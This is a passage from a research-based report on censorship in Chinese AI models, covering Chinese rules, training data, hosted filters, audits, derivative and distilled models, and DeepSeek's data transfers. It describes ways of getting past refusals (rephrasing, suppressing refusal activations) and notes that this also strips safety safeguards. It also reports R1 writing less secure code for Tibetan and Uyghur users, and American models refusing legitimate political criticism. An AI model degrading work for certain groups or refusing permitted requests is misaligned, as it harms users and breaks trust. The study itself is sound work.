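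The developer's nationality is still a strong warning about a hosted service from China, because the Chinese state can put pressure on the company that runs it. Nationality is a weaker guide to a downloaded model. A government choosing AI for its schools would learn more by testing the exact version it plans to use, in the languages its pupils speak, and by finding out who could alter that version later.

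## How state control of information gets into a model

A government can influence the text a model learns from. It can make the developer train the model to refuse certain questions or answer them in official terms. It can also require separate software that blocks questions and answers. Chinese rules for public AI services cover all three. American developers have no such duties, but their models also learn from Chinese state media.

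### What Chinese law requires, and of whom

China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven central government agencies issued in July 2023. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The article that requires this also bans obscenity, false information and the promotion of terrorism, so parts of it would be familiar in other countries. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model (for instance by retraining it) and report the matter to the authorities.

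The security assessments and algorithm filings apply only to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

These measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or a programming interface. They would not apply to a Chinese company that offered a model only in Brazil, or to a Brazilian company that ran downloaded weights for Brazilian customers.

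The measures don't require Chinese companies to censor the models they export. They can still affect exports, because a company that wants Chinese customers has to build a compliant model, and releasing that model everywhere is the cheapest option.

Beijing has since added rules for particular products instead of regulating AI through one general law (Legal 500, *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*). In March 2026 regulators began requiring ethics reviews for AI work that may pose ethical risks, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities took effect in July. These too apply to services offered to the public in China (Jiang, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, 2026). A draft revision of the country's basic internet rules, released at about the same time, would further expand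 official oversight of AI (MLex, *China seeks to rewrite internet rulebook, expand AI and platform oversight*, 2026).

Regulators have also been enforcing their rules. In September 2026 they reported removing 5.61 million pieces of content and acting against more than 49,000 accounts in a campaign against misuse of AI. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) lists the campaign's targets as false information, vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children, and does not mention political dissent. But regulators also said that Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, four of the country's main AI services, had tightened their review of training text and output.

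### How a service passes the official test

The measures are vague about what makes a model compliant. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, gives the details. It has been in force since November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped to draft it. The standard is formally only recommended, but it was written to support the filing process, so a company that ignored it would be taking a risk.

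The drafters list 31 kinds of risky content. Eight come under socialist core values, and the rest include discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. The drafters also suggest tests of a model's answers.

| Questions | Size of the question bank | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | At least 2,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 95% refused |
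| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The last row matters most for users abroad. Its questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". If testers draw 300 of them, the model may refuse no more than 15. A developer therefore can't pass by making its model refuse every question about China. The model has to discuss the political system without saying anything that harms the national image, and the easiest way to do that is to repeat the official account.

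The 90 per cent requirement applies to what the model itself writes, before any other software has processed it, so a developer that relied entirely on an outside filter would fail it. This gives developers a strong reason to build political control into the weights, and every downloaded copy then includes it.

It is unclear how strictly regulators apply these rules. The translators at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, doubt that regulators can enforce the more demanding ones while Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly.

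### What the training text contains and what it lacks

A model learns about a subject from what people have written about it, so a government can affect a model by publishing a great deal and by deleting what others publish. If thousands of websites repeat one official sentence about a Party congress, the model learns to give those words a high probability. If censors delete written accounts of a protest, the model learns little about it.

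In 2021, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained simple language software on Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that operates under Chinese censorship, and on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which does not. The software learns which words belong together, and its associations for subjects that the Party censors were very different depending on which encyclopedia it had learned from. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt recount the study in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*.

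Chinese developers also have to filter what remains. Under the 2025 standard, a developer samples each source before collecting from it, and rejects the whole source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". A source can be an entire web domain, so if 6 per cent of the articles on a foreign newspaper's website broke the rules, the developer would have to leave out the whole site, including its sports reports. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of a draft standard on training data, the translators note that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Party rule.

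### Training a model to refuse or to use official wording

A developer can also teach political limits directly in the second stage of training, when a model learns which requests to refuse. Workers write or label examples that pair sensitive questions with acceptable answers. Under the Chinese standard, these workers must pass an assessment that covers the relevant laws, and a reviewer must approve every example meant to make the model safer.

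This training changes the weights, but it rarely works perfectly. A model picks each word partly by chance, and a user can often get around a refusal by rephrasing the question or making it hypothetical. A company that faces penalties for a single embarrassing answer about Xi Jinping therefore has reason to add another layer of control.

### Filters around a hosted service

That layer is software that checks the user's question, the search results or the finished answer. It isn't part of the model, so someone who downloads the weights doesn't get it.

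Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues examined how five services censor in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented at a security conference in February 2026. With help from three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong). In March 2025 their program typed each question into each service five times, as a person would. They also decrypted the traffic between the browser and the service, which let them see text that the service had sent but the web page had hidden.

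**Questions blocked at least once in five attempts, out of 80 in each language**

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Blocks on questions were very consistent. Qwen, DeepSeek, Doubao and Kimi all blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both forms of Chinese before the model began to answer. Blocks on answers were much less predictable, because the model words its answer differently each time and may not include anything the filter catches. Of the 349 questions whose answers a service blocked at least once, only 29 had them blocked on all five attempts.

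In one test, researchers asked Qwen who the leader of China was. Its server sent a complete and accurate reply naming Xi Jinping, and then the web page replaced the reply with a content warning. DeepSeek's filter regularly blocked answers to the same question when they named Xi. In these cases the model produced the information and other software hid it. People who run a downloaded copy of V3, the DeepSeek model tested, avoid that filter.

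Ablove and colleagues counted only blocking by software outside the model, so the table doesn't rank the services by openness. Doubao's low numbers could mean that the service permits more discussion, or that its model already gives answers that need no blocking. The researchers also chose questions likely to trigger censorship, so an ordinary user would see far fewer blocks.

### Chinese state media in American training data

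Developers choose to add filters and refusal training, but a slant in the training text can get into a model without its developer intending it. The fullest evidence of this comes from *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, published in *Nature* in May 2026.

The researchers began with two collections of state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected for publication. One held 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set of web pages, for documents that shared many five-word sequences with the state texts.

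About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched state-coordinated text. The share was much higher for political topics, reaching almost 24 per cent for one search term, but close to the average for pages about football or the weather. The matching documents outnumbered pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to one, or by 12 to one when the researchers also counted text copied from Wikipedia.

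OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorised phrases from state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of such media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of them nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The training data very probably included the state texts, but this test can't establish whether those texts changed the models' answers about politics.

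### An experiment with Llama

To test the effect on answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model from Meta whose original training included very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted articles on similar topics from state-controlled media, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave all three the same training in English to follow instructions.

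GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each version's answers about Chinese politics with those of the original model, which had no extra Chinese training. If the extra training had made no difference, GPT-4o should have judged the new answers more favourable to the Chinese government about half the time. It did so almost 80 per cent of the time for a version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles. Training on unscripted news and ordinary web pages had weaker effects in the same direction.

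In one example, when asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both said it was. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles replied that China was a democratic country whose system reflected "people's democracy". The scripted articles had the strongest effect in Chinese, a weaker effect in Japanese and Korean, which share some characters with Chinese, and some effect in English.

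This experiment probably exaggerates the effect in commercial models. The scripted articles came last in Llama's main training, and models tend to retain recent material better. In a commercial model's training data, state media are mixed with trillions of other words. The experiment shows that such text can shift a model's politics, but it doesn't measure how much it has shifted ChatGPT's.

### The same question in two languages

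If Chinese state media influence a commercial model, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. The assistants judged the answer originally written in Chinese more favourable to Beijing in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance.

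Larger models showed a bigger gap. In another test, GPT-4o judged answers from OpenAI's models, including its own. It found the Chinese answer more favourable 72.6 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84 per cent of the time for GPT-4o. When Claude Opus judged Anthropic's models, the figures were 68.8 per cent for the smaller Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for Opus. Correcting these results with a sample of human ratings changed them little. The pattern also held for questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

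People who write in Chinese might think better of China than people who write in English, even without state control. The Llama experiment suggests that this explains part of the gap, because ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable. But scripted news had a stronger effect than other news on similar topics, so state scripting probably also contributes.

Waight and colleagues then looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their main language. This excluded languages such as Spanish, where no single government controls most of what people write. The researchers asked four American models roughly 134 questions about each country, in both its own language and English. Where the press was less free, the local-language answers tended to be more favourable to the government than the English ones. In the freest countries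 there was little difference, and the local-language answers were sometimes slightly more critical.

This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. The pattern still held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language. They acknowledge that none of their tests is decisive alone, that they could identify only part of the text that states influence, and that nobody can compare today's commercial models with otherwise identical ones trained without state media.

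The article spent almost a year and a half in review, and by then companies had retired most of the models in it, so the researchers repeated the tests on newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that their findings held. They also say they have no evidence that governments had been trying to influence AI models, and Beijing wrote its scripts for Chinese newspaper readers.

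### Two scripts for one language

A translated question never means exactly the same thing as the original, so comparing a model's answers in Chinese and English leaves some doubt. In 2025, Ahmed and colleagues avoided this problem by writing Chinese questions with the same words and grammar in both simplified and traditional characters. A model processes the two scripts as different symbols, and the text it was trained on in each script comes mostly from different places.

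Researchers use the term censorship bias for the slant a model acquires from text that censors have cut or altered. To measure it, they built a program that could tell censored from uncensored Chinese writing with 91 per cent accuracy. They found evidence of the bias in every popular model they tested. When asked in simplified characters about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, ChatGPT described their music and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. It described mass detention, surveillance and genocide when asked in traditional characters.

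The comparison shows that a model's answers follow the writing it learned from. The answer in traditional characters may not always be more accurate, because Taiwanese writers have political views of their own. But on the Uyghurs, the simplified answer left out the most important facts. Ahmed and colleagues also looked for text from 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship rules in Common Crawl, the huge web archive from which CulturaX and many other training sets come. They found text from 325 of them.

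Users of American models are therefore still exposed to Chinese state influence. A Malaysian who asks ChatGPT about Chinese politics in simplified characters avoids DeepSeek's filters but still gets answers shaped partly by Chinese censors and propagandists. A developer's own choices probably tilt answers a good deal further, since Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek's R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 per cent of their questions.

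American models can also apply foreign speech laws where those laws have no force. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, sent requests for political criticism to ten models from within Australia. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Multi-part case study on China's media* that the models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14 per cent about freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick explained one refusal by saying that such criticism could be illegal in China. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, so developers can evidently avoid this problem.

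### Different causes, different remedies

When censorship is deliberate, a regulator sets a rule and a developer carries it out. Someone who runs the model elsewhere can drop the filter and try to train away the refusals. A model can also pick up a slant from its training text without anyone deciding that it should. OpenAI, for example, could not make its models' Chinese answers more like their English ones by deleting a refusal rule, and it is hard to remove a particular influence after training without making the model worse.

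Developers could remove state-coordinated text before training, but blocking official websites wouldn't be enough, because only 12 per cent of the matching documents in CulturaX came from known government or news sites. Developers would have to search for the copied wording itself, as Waight and colleagues did. Labelling such text might be better than deleting it, because a model that had never seen official statements couldn't explain Beijing's position.

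A company could instead have its model translate each Chinese question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. That would close the visible gap between answers in the two languages, but Waight and colleagues point out that it would leave the underlying influence in place. Users can already ask an important question in more than one language and compare the answers.

The supply of independent text may be the hardest part to fix. State media usually publish for free, while many independent newspapers charge readers, and some, including the New York Times, have sued to stop AI companies from using their articles without payment. If a training set holds two state articles for every eight independent ones, losing half the independent articles raises the state's share from 20 to 33 per cent, even though the government has published nothing new.

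## What Chinese models say on censored subjects, and what remains after others adapt them

Chinese rules give developers strong reasons to build political limits into their models, but only tests of the finished models can show how far those limits reach. Several teams have run such tests since 2023, and their headline figures vary widely, partly because the teams counted different things.

The simplest form of censorship is refusal, which lets the user know that something is missing. A model can also answer but leave out the important facts. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe a model that answered a question about internet censorship by saying that the government manages the internet lawfully. It never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Other answers are false. Pan and Xu quote one that described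 Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A model may also use official phrasing. DeepSeek's R1 answered a question about Taiwan's democracy movement by stating that the island had been part of China "since ancient times". An audit that counts only refusals misses these other forms of censorship, which users are also more likely to overlook.

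### What the audits found

One of the most systematic comparisons is Pan and Xu's 2026 study in PNAS Nexus. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in most cases asking each question in 100 separate conversations. They questioned every model in simplified Chinese, and all but Baidu's Ernie Bot in English as well. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that Beijing had blocked, and events censored on social media.

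When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent. Pan and Xu also measured the share of answers that lacked the key facts altogether. DeepSeek did worst, at around 22 per cent. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 per cent, were within the 6 to 10 per cent range of OpenAI's models, though BaiChuan refused so often that it had fewer chances to be wrong. Some false answers may reflect gaps in training data rather than a rule, since a model trained on almost nothing about Liu Xiaobo might have made something up.

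Chinese models might also refuse more often because they are weaker, or because their developers had different customers in mind. To check this, Pan and Xu compared the models on 30 less sensitive questions, about subjects that a censored Chinese search engine still covers. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, which suggests political control rather than poor engineering. Pan and Xu don't claim to prove that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before the 2023 measures took effect, but its academic origins might explain its fewer refusals just as well.

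NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, looked for false statements instead. It tested ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media on Ernie, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao. According to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*, the models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60 per cent of the time in English and 67 per cent of the time in Mandarin. These figures include evasions. When NewsGuard asked whether Taiwan's president held a Chinese identity card, for example, the models restated Beijing's position on Taiwan without answering. NewsGuard tested only two of the ten claims on Western models, so the comparison is limited, but nearly all of those models rejected both.

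In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested how closely three DeepSeek models and four American ones followed the Chinese Communist Party's line, as iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models* reports. The test used 190 questions in English and Chinese on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, announced that DeepSeek's models had repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as the American ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the announcement to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The government therefore had a stake in the result, and the ratio alone doesn't show how common such narratives were.

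That December, CAISI reported that answers from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, with very little agreement in Spanish or Arabic. Its score in Chinese was close to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had added questions since its DeepSeek report, so the percentages in the two reports can't be compared. They also describe models from 2025, and a new version can behave quite differently on politics. In 2026, CAISI evaluated the capabilities of two successors, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.

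The China Media Project found that a small Qwen2.5 model from Alibaba would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages, while a newer and larger Qwen3 model refused questions that the older one had answered. Its researchers read the answers closely instead of scoring them. They were especially interested in what they call soft propaganda, an ordinary-looking answer that steers the reader. When they asked DeepSeek how many children had died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, it gave no number but praised the government's "swift" response.

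The project tested models from ten companies, some of them built on Chinese originals, and concluded that none was completely free of official guidance. That conclusion takes little to support, since one slanted answer is enough for a model to fail. The researchers also tried to uncover the rules a Qwen3 model followed by starting its hidden reasoning with a sentence about remembering what its training had taught it to say about China. The model continued with a list that included staying positive and avoiding criticism. It might have invented these rules, because the opening sentence implied that they existed. However, *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* (Cook, 2026) reports that the same model's rules for the United States were to be "neutral and objective". The researchers' wording alone wouldn't explain that difference.

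### How the language changes the answer

Chinese models usually show more censorship in Chinese. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese than in English, though the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. CAISI found a very large difference between languages for Kimi K2 Thinking, but it measured agreement with the Party rather than refusals, so the two results don't contradict each other.

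The China Media Project found the opposite pattern in Qwen3. On Xinjiang, the model defended the Chinese government aggressively in English but cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in Thai and Hindi. Qwen2.5 listed criticisms of China's international reputation in English, Malay and Vietnamese, but not in Thai or Hindi.

Chinese models can also give slanted answers on subjects other than China. Policy Genome, a non-profit, put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six models from different countries. Cook reports that DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate, while several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details. Seven questions are too few to give a reliable rate of such answers, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a model that is accurate in English will be accurate in Swahili.

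### Sensitive questions and ordinary use

Like the researchers who tested the filters on Chinese apps, the auditors chose subjects they knew Beijing controlled. A refusal rate of 36 per cent therefore applies only to those questions. Pan and Xu also wrote their list in June 2023, before some of the models existed. A developer could have trained a later model to handle the most famous topics but not the others.

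The filters and training used for censorship sometimes affect answers to harmless questions too. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, perhaps because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, cites a 2025 analysis that found Party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism. These cases don't show how often this happens.

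The effect also depends on who is asking. Pan and Xu point out that people who already know about Tiananmen often ask about it only to test the model, and they learn little from a refusal. A student who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo is more easily misled, because a confident false answer gives no sign that anything is wrong.

### Less secure code for Tibetans and Uyghurs

Political training may even affect work unrelated to politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the American security company's experiment on the full R1 model. The researchers ran the downloaded weights themselves, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the results. They gave the model 50 programming tasks and changed only the phrase describing the customer in its standing instructions. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of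 the instructions, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

When the instructions described no particular customer, 19 per cent of R1's code contained serious security flaws. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing bans, also made the code significantly less secure. In a follow-up test, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site worked, but anyone could open the administrator's page. Websites for a football fan club had milder flaws.

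The Tibetan figure is not very precise, because it comes from only 250 of the 30,250 prompts. About 68 of those produced flawed programs, where 48 would have been normal. With 121 versions of the instructions, a few large differences would appear by chance, and the one CrowdStrike emphasises probably exaggerates the effect. The result is more convincing because mentioning several other politically sensitive groups had a similar effect. An AI judge graded the code, and its verdicts matched a human expert's on 91 per cent of a sample of 85 answers.

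CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained R1 to write bad code, so the finding isn't evidence of a planted backdoor. It guesses that political training led the model to associate these groups with bad things, and that this affected the code it wrote. The researchers saw the same pattern, often more strongly, in a smaller Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. This partly replicates the result, but the same team ran the same tasks. Finding the pattern in independent tests of newer models would be much better evidence that the problem is general.

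### The developer's app and the same weights elsewhere

How much political control reaches a user depends on who has handled the model since its developer finished it. People may use the developer's app, the unaltered weights on another company's computers, a fine-tuned derivative, or a model distilled from the original.

The developer's app adds filters on top of the restrictions a model learned in training, but it isn't always more restrictive than the downloadable model. The China Media Project put the same questions to Kimi K2 Thinking on Moonshot's international website and to the downloadable weights on another host. The weights alone produced official-sounding answers about Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The website, which could search the internet, gave balanced answers on both subjects and cited sources such as Human Rights Watch. On some other questions, including ones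 about Xinjiang, the website began to answer from international sources and then replaced the text with a refusal.

The website also recommended the same study tour of southern Xinjiang each time the researchers asked about Uyghur cultural exchanges. One of the universities behind the tour had worked with Xinjiang's government on its international publicity.

Running the weights elsewhere removes the filters but not what the model learned in training. In CrowdStrike's test, R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time. Sometimes it wrote a full plan for the task in its visible reasoning, then refused in one line. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of R1's censorship, also found it in locally run weights. Versions vary a great deal, though. The China Media Project found almost no official guidance in DeepSeek's R1-Zero and some of the highest levels in R1-0528.

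Customers of the cloud companies and software makers that use such weights are exposed to this second kind of control, and they may not know which model they are using. The Decoder reports that Boox, an e-reader maker, switched its assistant to a Chinese model. The assistant then blocked the words "Winnie the Pooh", a nickname critics use for Xi Jinping, and denied the Uyghur genocide. After complaints, Boox went back to an OpenAI model.

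### Derivatives in Japan and Malaysia

Further training can remove political limits even when nobody intends it to. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) compared 17 Chinese models, four Japanese derivatives of Qwen and four of Meta's Llama models. It used 300 questions from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University wrote to support China's AI safety requirements. A program searched the answers for phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "as an AI language model".

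**Answers that contained a refusal or reservation**

| Group | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models | 40.7% | 0% | 67.0% |
| 4 Japanese derivatives | 11.7% | 0% | 35.7% |
| 4 Llama models | 5.8% | 0% | 21.3% |

The four derivatives varied widely around their average. Two never refused or hedged, one did so 11 per cent of the time, and the fourth did so almost as often as a typical Chinese model. All four had received further training on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi could not tell why this had worked for two of them and not for the others.

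Counting phrases is a crude way to measure censorship. Many of the questions are requests for help with something dubious, such as using emotional manipulation to distort history, and a cautious American model might refuse them too. The program can also miss official phrasing that contains no refusal, such as one derivative's reply that Taiwan was an inseparable part of China. Ito and Takaguchi did read individual answers from the two models that scored zero and confirmed that much of the political character had gone. But they asked everything in Chinese, while most customers of a Japanese model would ask in Japanese.

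The China Media Project questioned a Qwen2.5 derivative from the Japanese company Abeja in Japanese. Asked about human rights in Xinjiang, the model eventually answered in Chinese. It listed the allegations alongside Beijing's denials, and in one reply it described itself as "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". The researchers also tested NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslims that uses DeepSeek's V3. It gave a balanced answer when they asked in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", but when they misspelt "its" as "it's", it said that Taiwan had always belonged to China.

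The researchers concluded that the original model's political training was still there under the local additions. That is plausible, but a single typing error is weak evidence, because answers vary by chance and the project asked doubtful questions only three times. The project's broader claim, that controls carry over to derivative models, holds for some of them, but Ito and Takaguchi's two models with no refusals are good evidence that it doesn't hold equally for all.

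Adaptation can also add censorship of a different kind. The China Media Project tested a version of Qwen2.5 adapted by a university in the United Arab Emirates. The model described abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen when asked in English, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable. Beijing has no obvious reason to protect the Emirates' reputation, so the local developer or the Arabic training text is a more likely source.

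Users of derivatives are in some ways the least able to protect themselves, because the product carries a local company's name. Ito and Takaguchi note that official Japanese projects had registered some of these models as "domestic base models", which a buyer could easily take to mean they had no foreign origin.

### What a distilled model inherits

The subject of the original model's answers largely determines what a distilled model inherits. In July 2026 CTGT, a San Francisco company, reported that a model could learn from DeepSeek without picking up its censorship. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the test in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, which he posted online as cgorlla. CTGT used answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash to train OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to solve financial problems.

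CTGT then asked both models 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward famine with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. This separates models that avoid Chinese subjects from those that avoid all painful history. Four AI judges from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with 96 scores given by people. On the main political questions, DeepSeek's scores for the Chinese subjects and their counterparts differed by about 45 points. The students' results were within one point of those of the American models they had started from.

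*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) gives an example in which DeepSeek claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the student model described "internment-type facilities". The headline goes further than the experiment, because CTGT didn't remove censorship from DeepSeek's model. It started with an American model that had no such censorship and found that training it on finance didn't add any.

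Several readers of Gorlla's post thought the result was obvious, because the financial training material contained nothing politically sensitive. Gorlla answered that the point was to test for subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from unrelated material. In a 2025 experiment, a model made to like owls passed that preference to a student through lists of numbers. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) likewise found that unwanted behaviour could pass from teacher to student through harmless training data. They used a Llama and a Qwen model as teachers and altered each to strengthen or weaken the behaviour.

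Subliminal learning seems to work mainly when teacher and student start from the same or closely related weights, and CTGT's two models did not. The company planned to test a Chinese teacher with a Qwen student next, which would be a harder case. The training also used only a few hundred examples, going by figures one reader quoted from CTGT's article, and so few are unlikely to change a model's politics much.

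CrowdStrike's test of a Llama model suggests the opposite. DeepSeek had trained the model on R1's answers to a far wider range of tasks, and it showed R1's political bias in programming even though it started from American weights. Both results could easily be true. A bank that distils only financial reasoning runs little risk of copying the bias, but a general chatbot could pass much of it on to users if its developer trained it on DeepSeek's answers on every subject, including history.

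CTGT also has a financial interest in the result. It sells distilled models to financial firms, some of which have hesitated to use anything connected with Chinese AI. Gorlla told Albergotti that the models CTGT sells don't use Chinese ones, but the company would still gain if customers became less nervous about distillation. CTGT has published its questions and code, so others can repeat the test. So far, the result covers only one teacher model and one family of student models.

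### Removing political refusals on purpose

A model that refuses to discuss an event may still have learned a great deal about it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that recent models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax all scored below 30 per cent for honesty on censored subjects. Fairly simple changes in how the researchers presented the questions made the answers much more truthful, so the weights must already have contained the facts.

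Developers can try to make such a change permanent by training the model on full and accurate answers to questions it used to refuse, or by finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and suppressing it. Both methods can stop a model from refusing, but neither can restore facts that censors kept out of its training text, and suppressing refusals doesn't correct a slanted account. The China Media Project found that models that developers had "uncensored" in this way would discuss forbidden topics but still guided the reader towards Beijing's view. It attributes this to the cost of thorough retraining and to how few developers know enough about China to recognise the subtler slant.

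Removing a model's censorship can also remove useful refusals. Albergotti points out that if censorship is easy to remove, so are the safeguards that stop a model from helping with a cyberattack. A careful developer therefore has to separate political refusals from the others and test both afterwards.

Censorship that has been trained out of a model may also return. Companies often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The China Media Project cites cases in which Chinese political controls came back after compression, even though developers outside China had trained them away. A company that tests the full-sized model and then installs a compressed copy could bring back the censorship without noticing.

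## Whether surveillance comes with the technology

A company that removes the censorship from a Chinese model may still worry that Beijing will see what its staff type into it. People who warn that surveillance comes with Chinese AI may mean that a provider reads its users' questions, that a downloaded model contains a hidden function, or that a Chinese firm sells foreign governments tools to watch their own citizens. The evidence and remedies for these three claims differ a great deal.

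### What happens to a question sent to DeepSeek

Encryption hides a question on its way from DeepSeek's app to the company's computers, but the company has to decrypt it before the model can answer. DeepSeek can then store the question and the answer, and its privacy policy says it keeps personal data in China. ChatGPT and other hosted services work much the same way, though their servers are elsewhere.

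South Korea was the first country to publish the results of an investigation into DeepSeek, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). Its data protection commission found that in one month, from mid-January 2025, DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking the users or mentioning the transfers in its privacy policy. One of the Chinese companies, Volcano, is an affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that Volcano received the text of users' prompts as well as details of their devices and apps. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's cloud services to fix security weaknesses and improve the app. The commission thought DeepSeek did not need to send the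 prompts, and DeepSeek stopped doing so on 10 April.

The commission estimated that the transfers might have affected 1.5 million users. That figure looks like the app's 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, which would count someone who used the app daily 30 times. The true number could be much smaller.

DeepSeek published a privacy policy in Korean on 28 April, accepted some of the commission's recommendations and resumed downloads, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. The reported findings describe careless handling of data, but not Chinese officials reading it. A US House committee went further that month, claiming that DeepSeek sent American users' data to the Communist Party through systems connected to China Mobile, a state-owned operator. Such a connection would give the state a chance to read the data, but it doesn't prove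 that anyone did.

### What Chinese and American officials can demand

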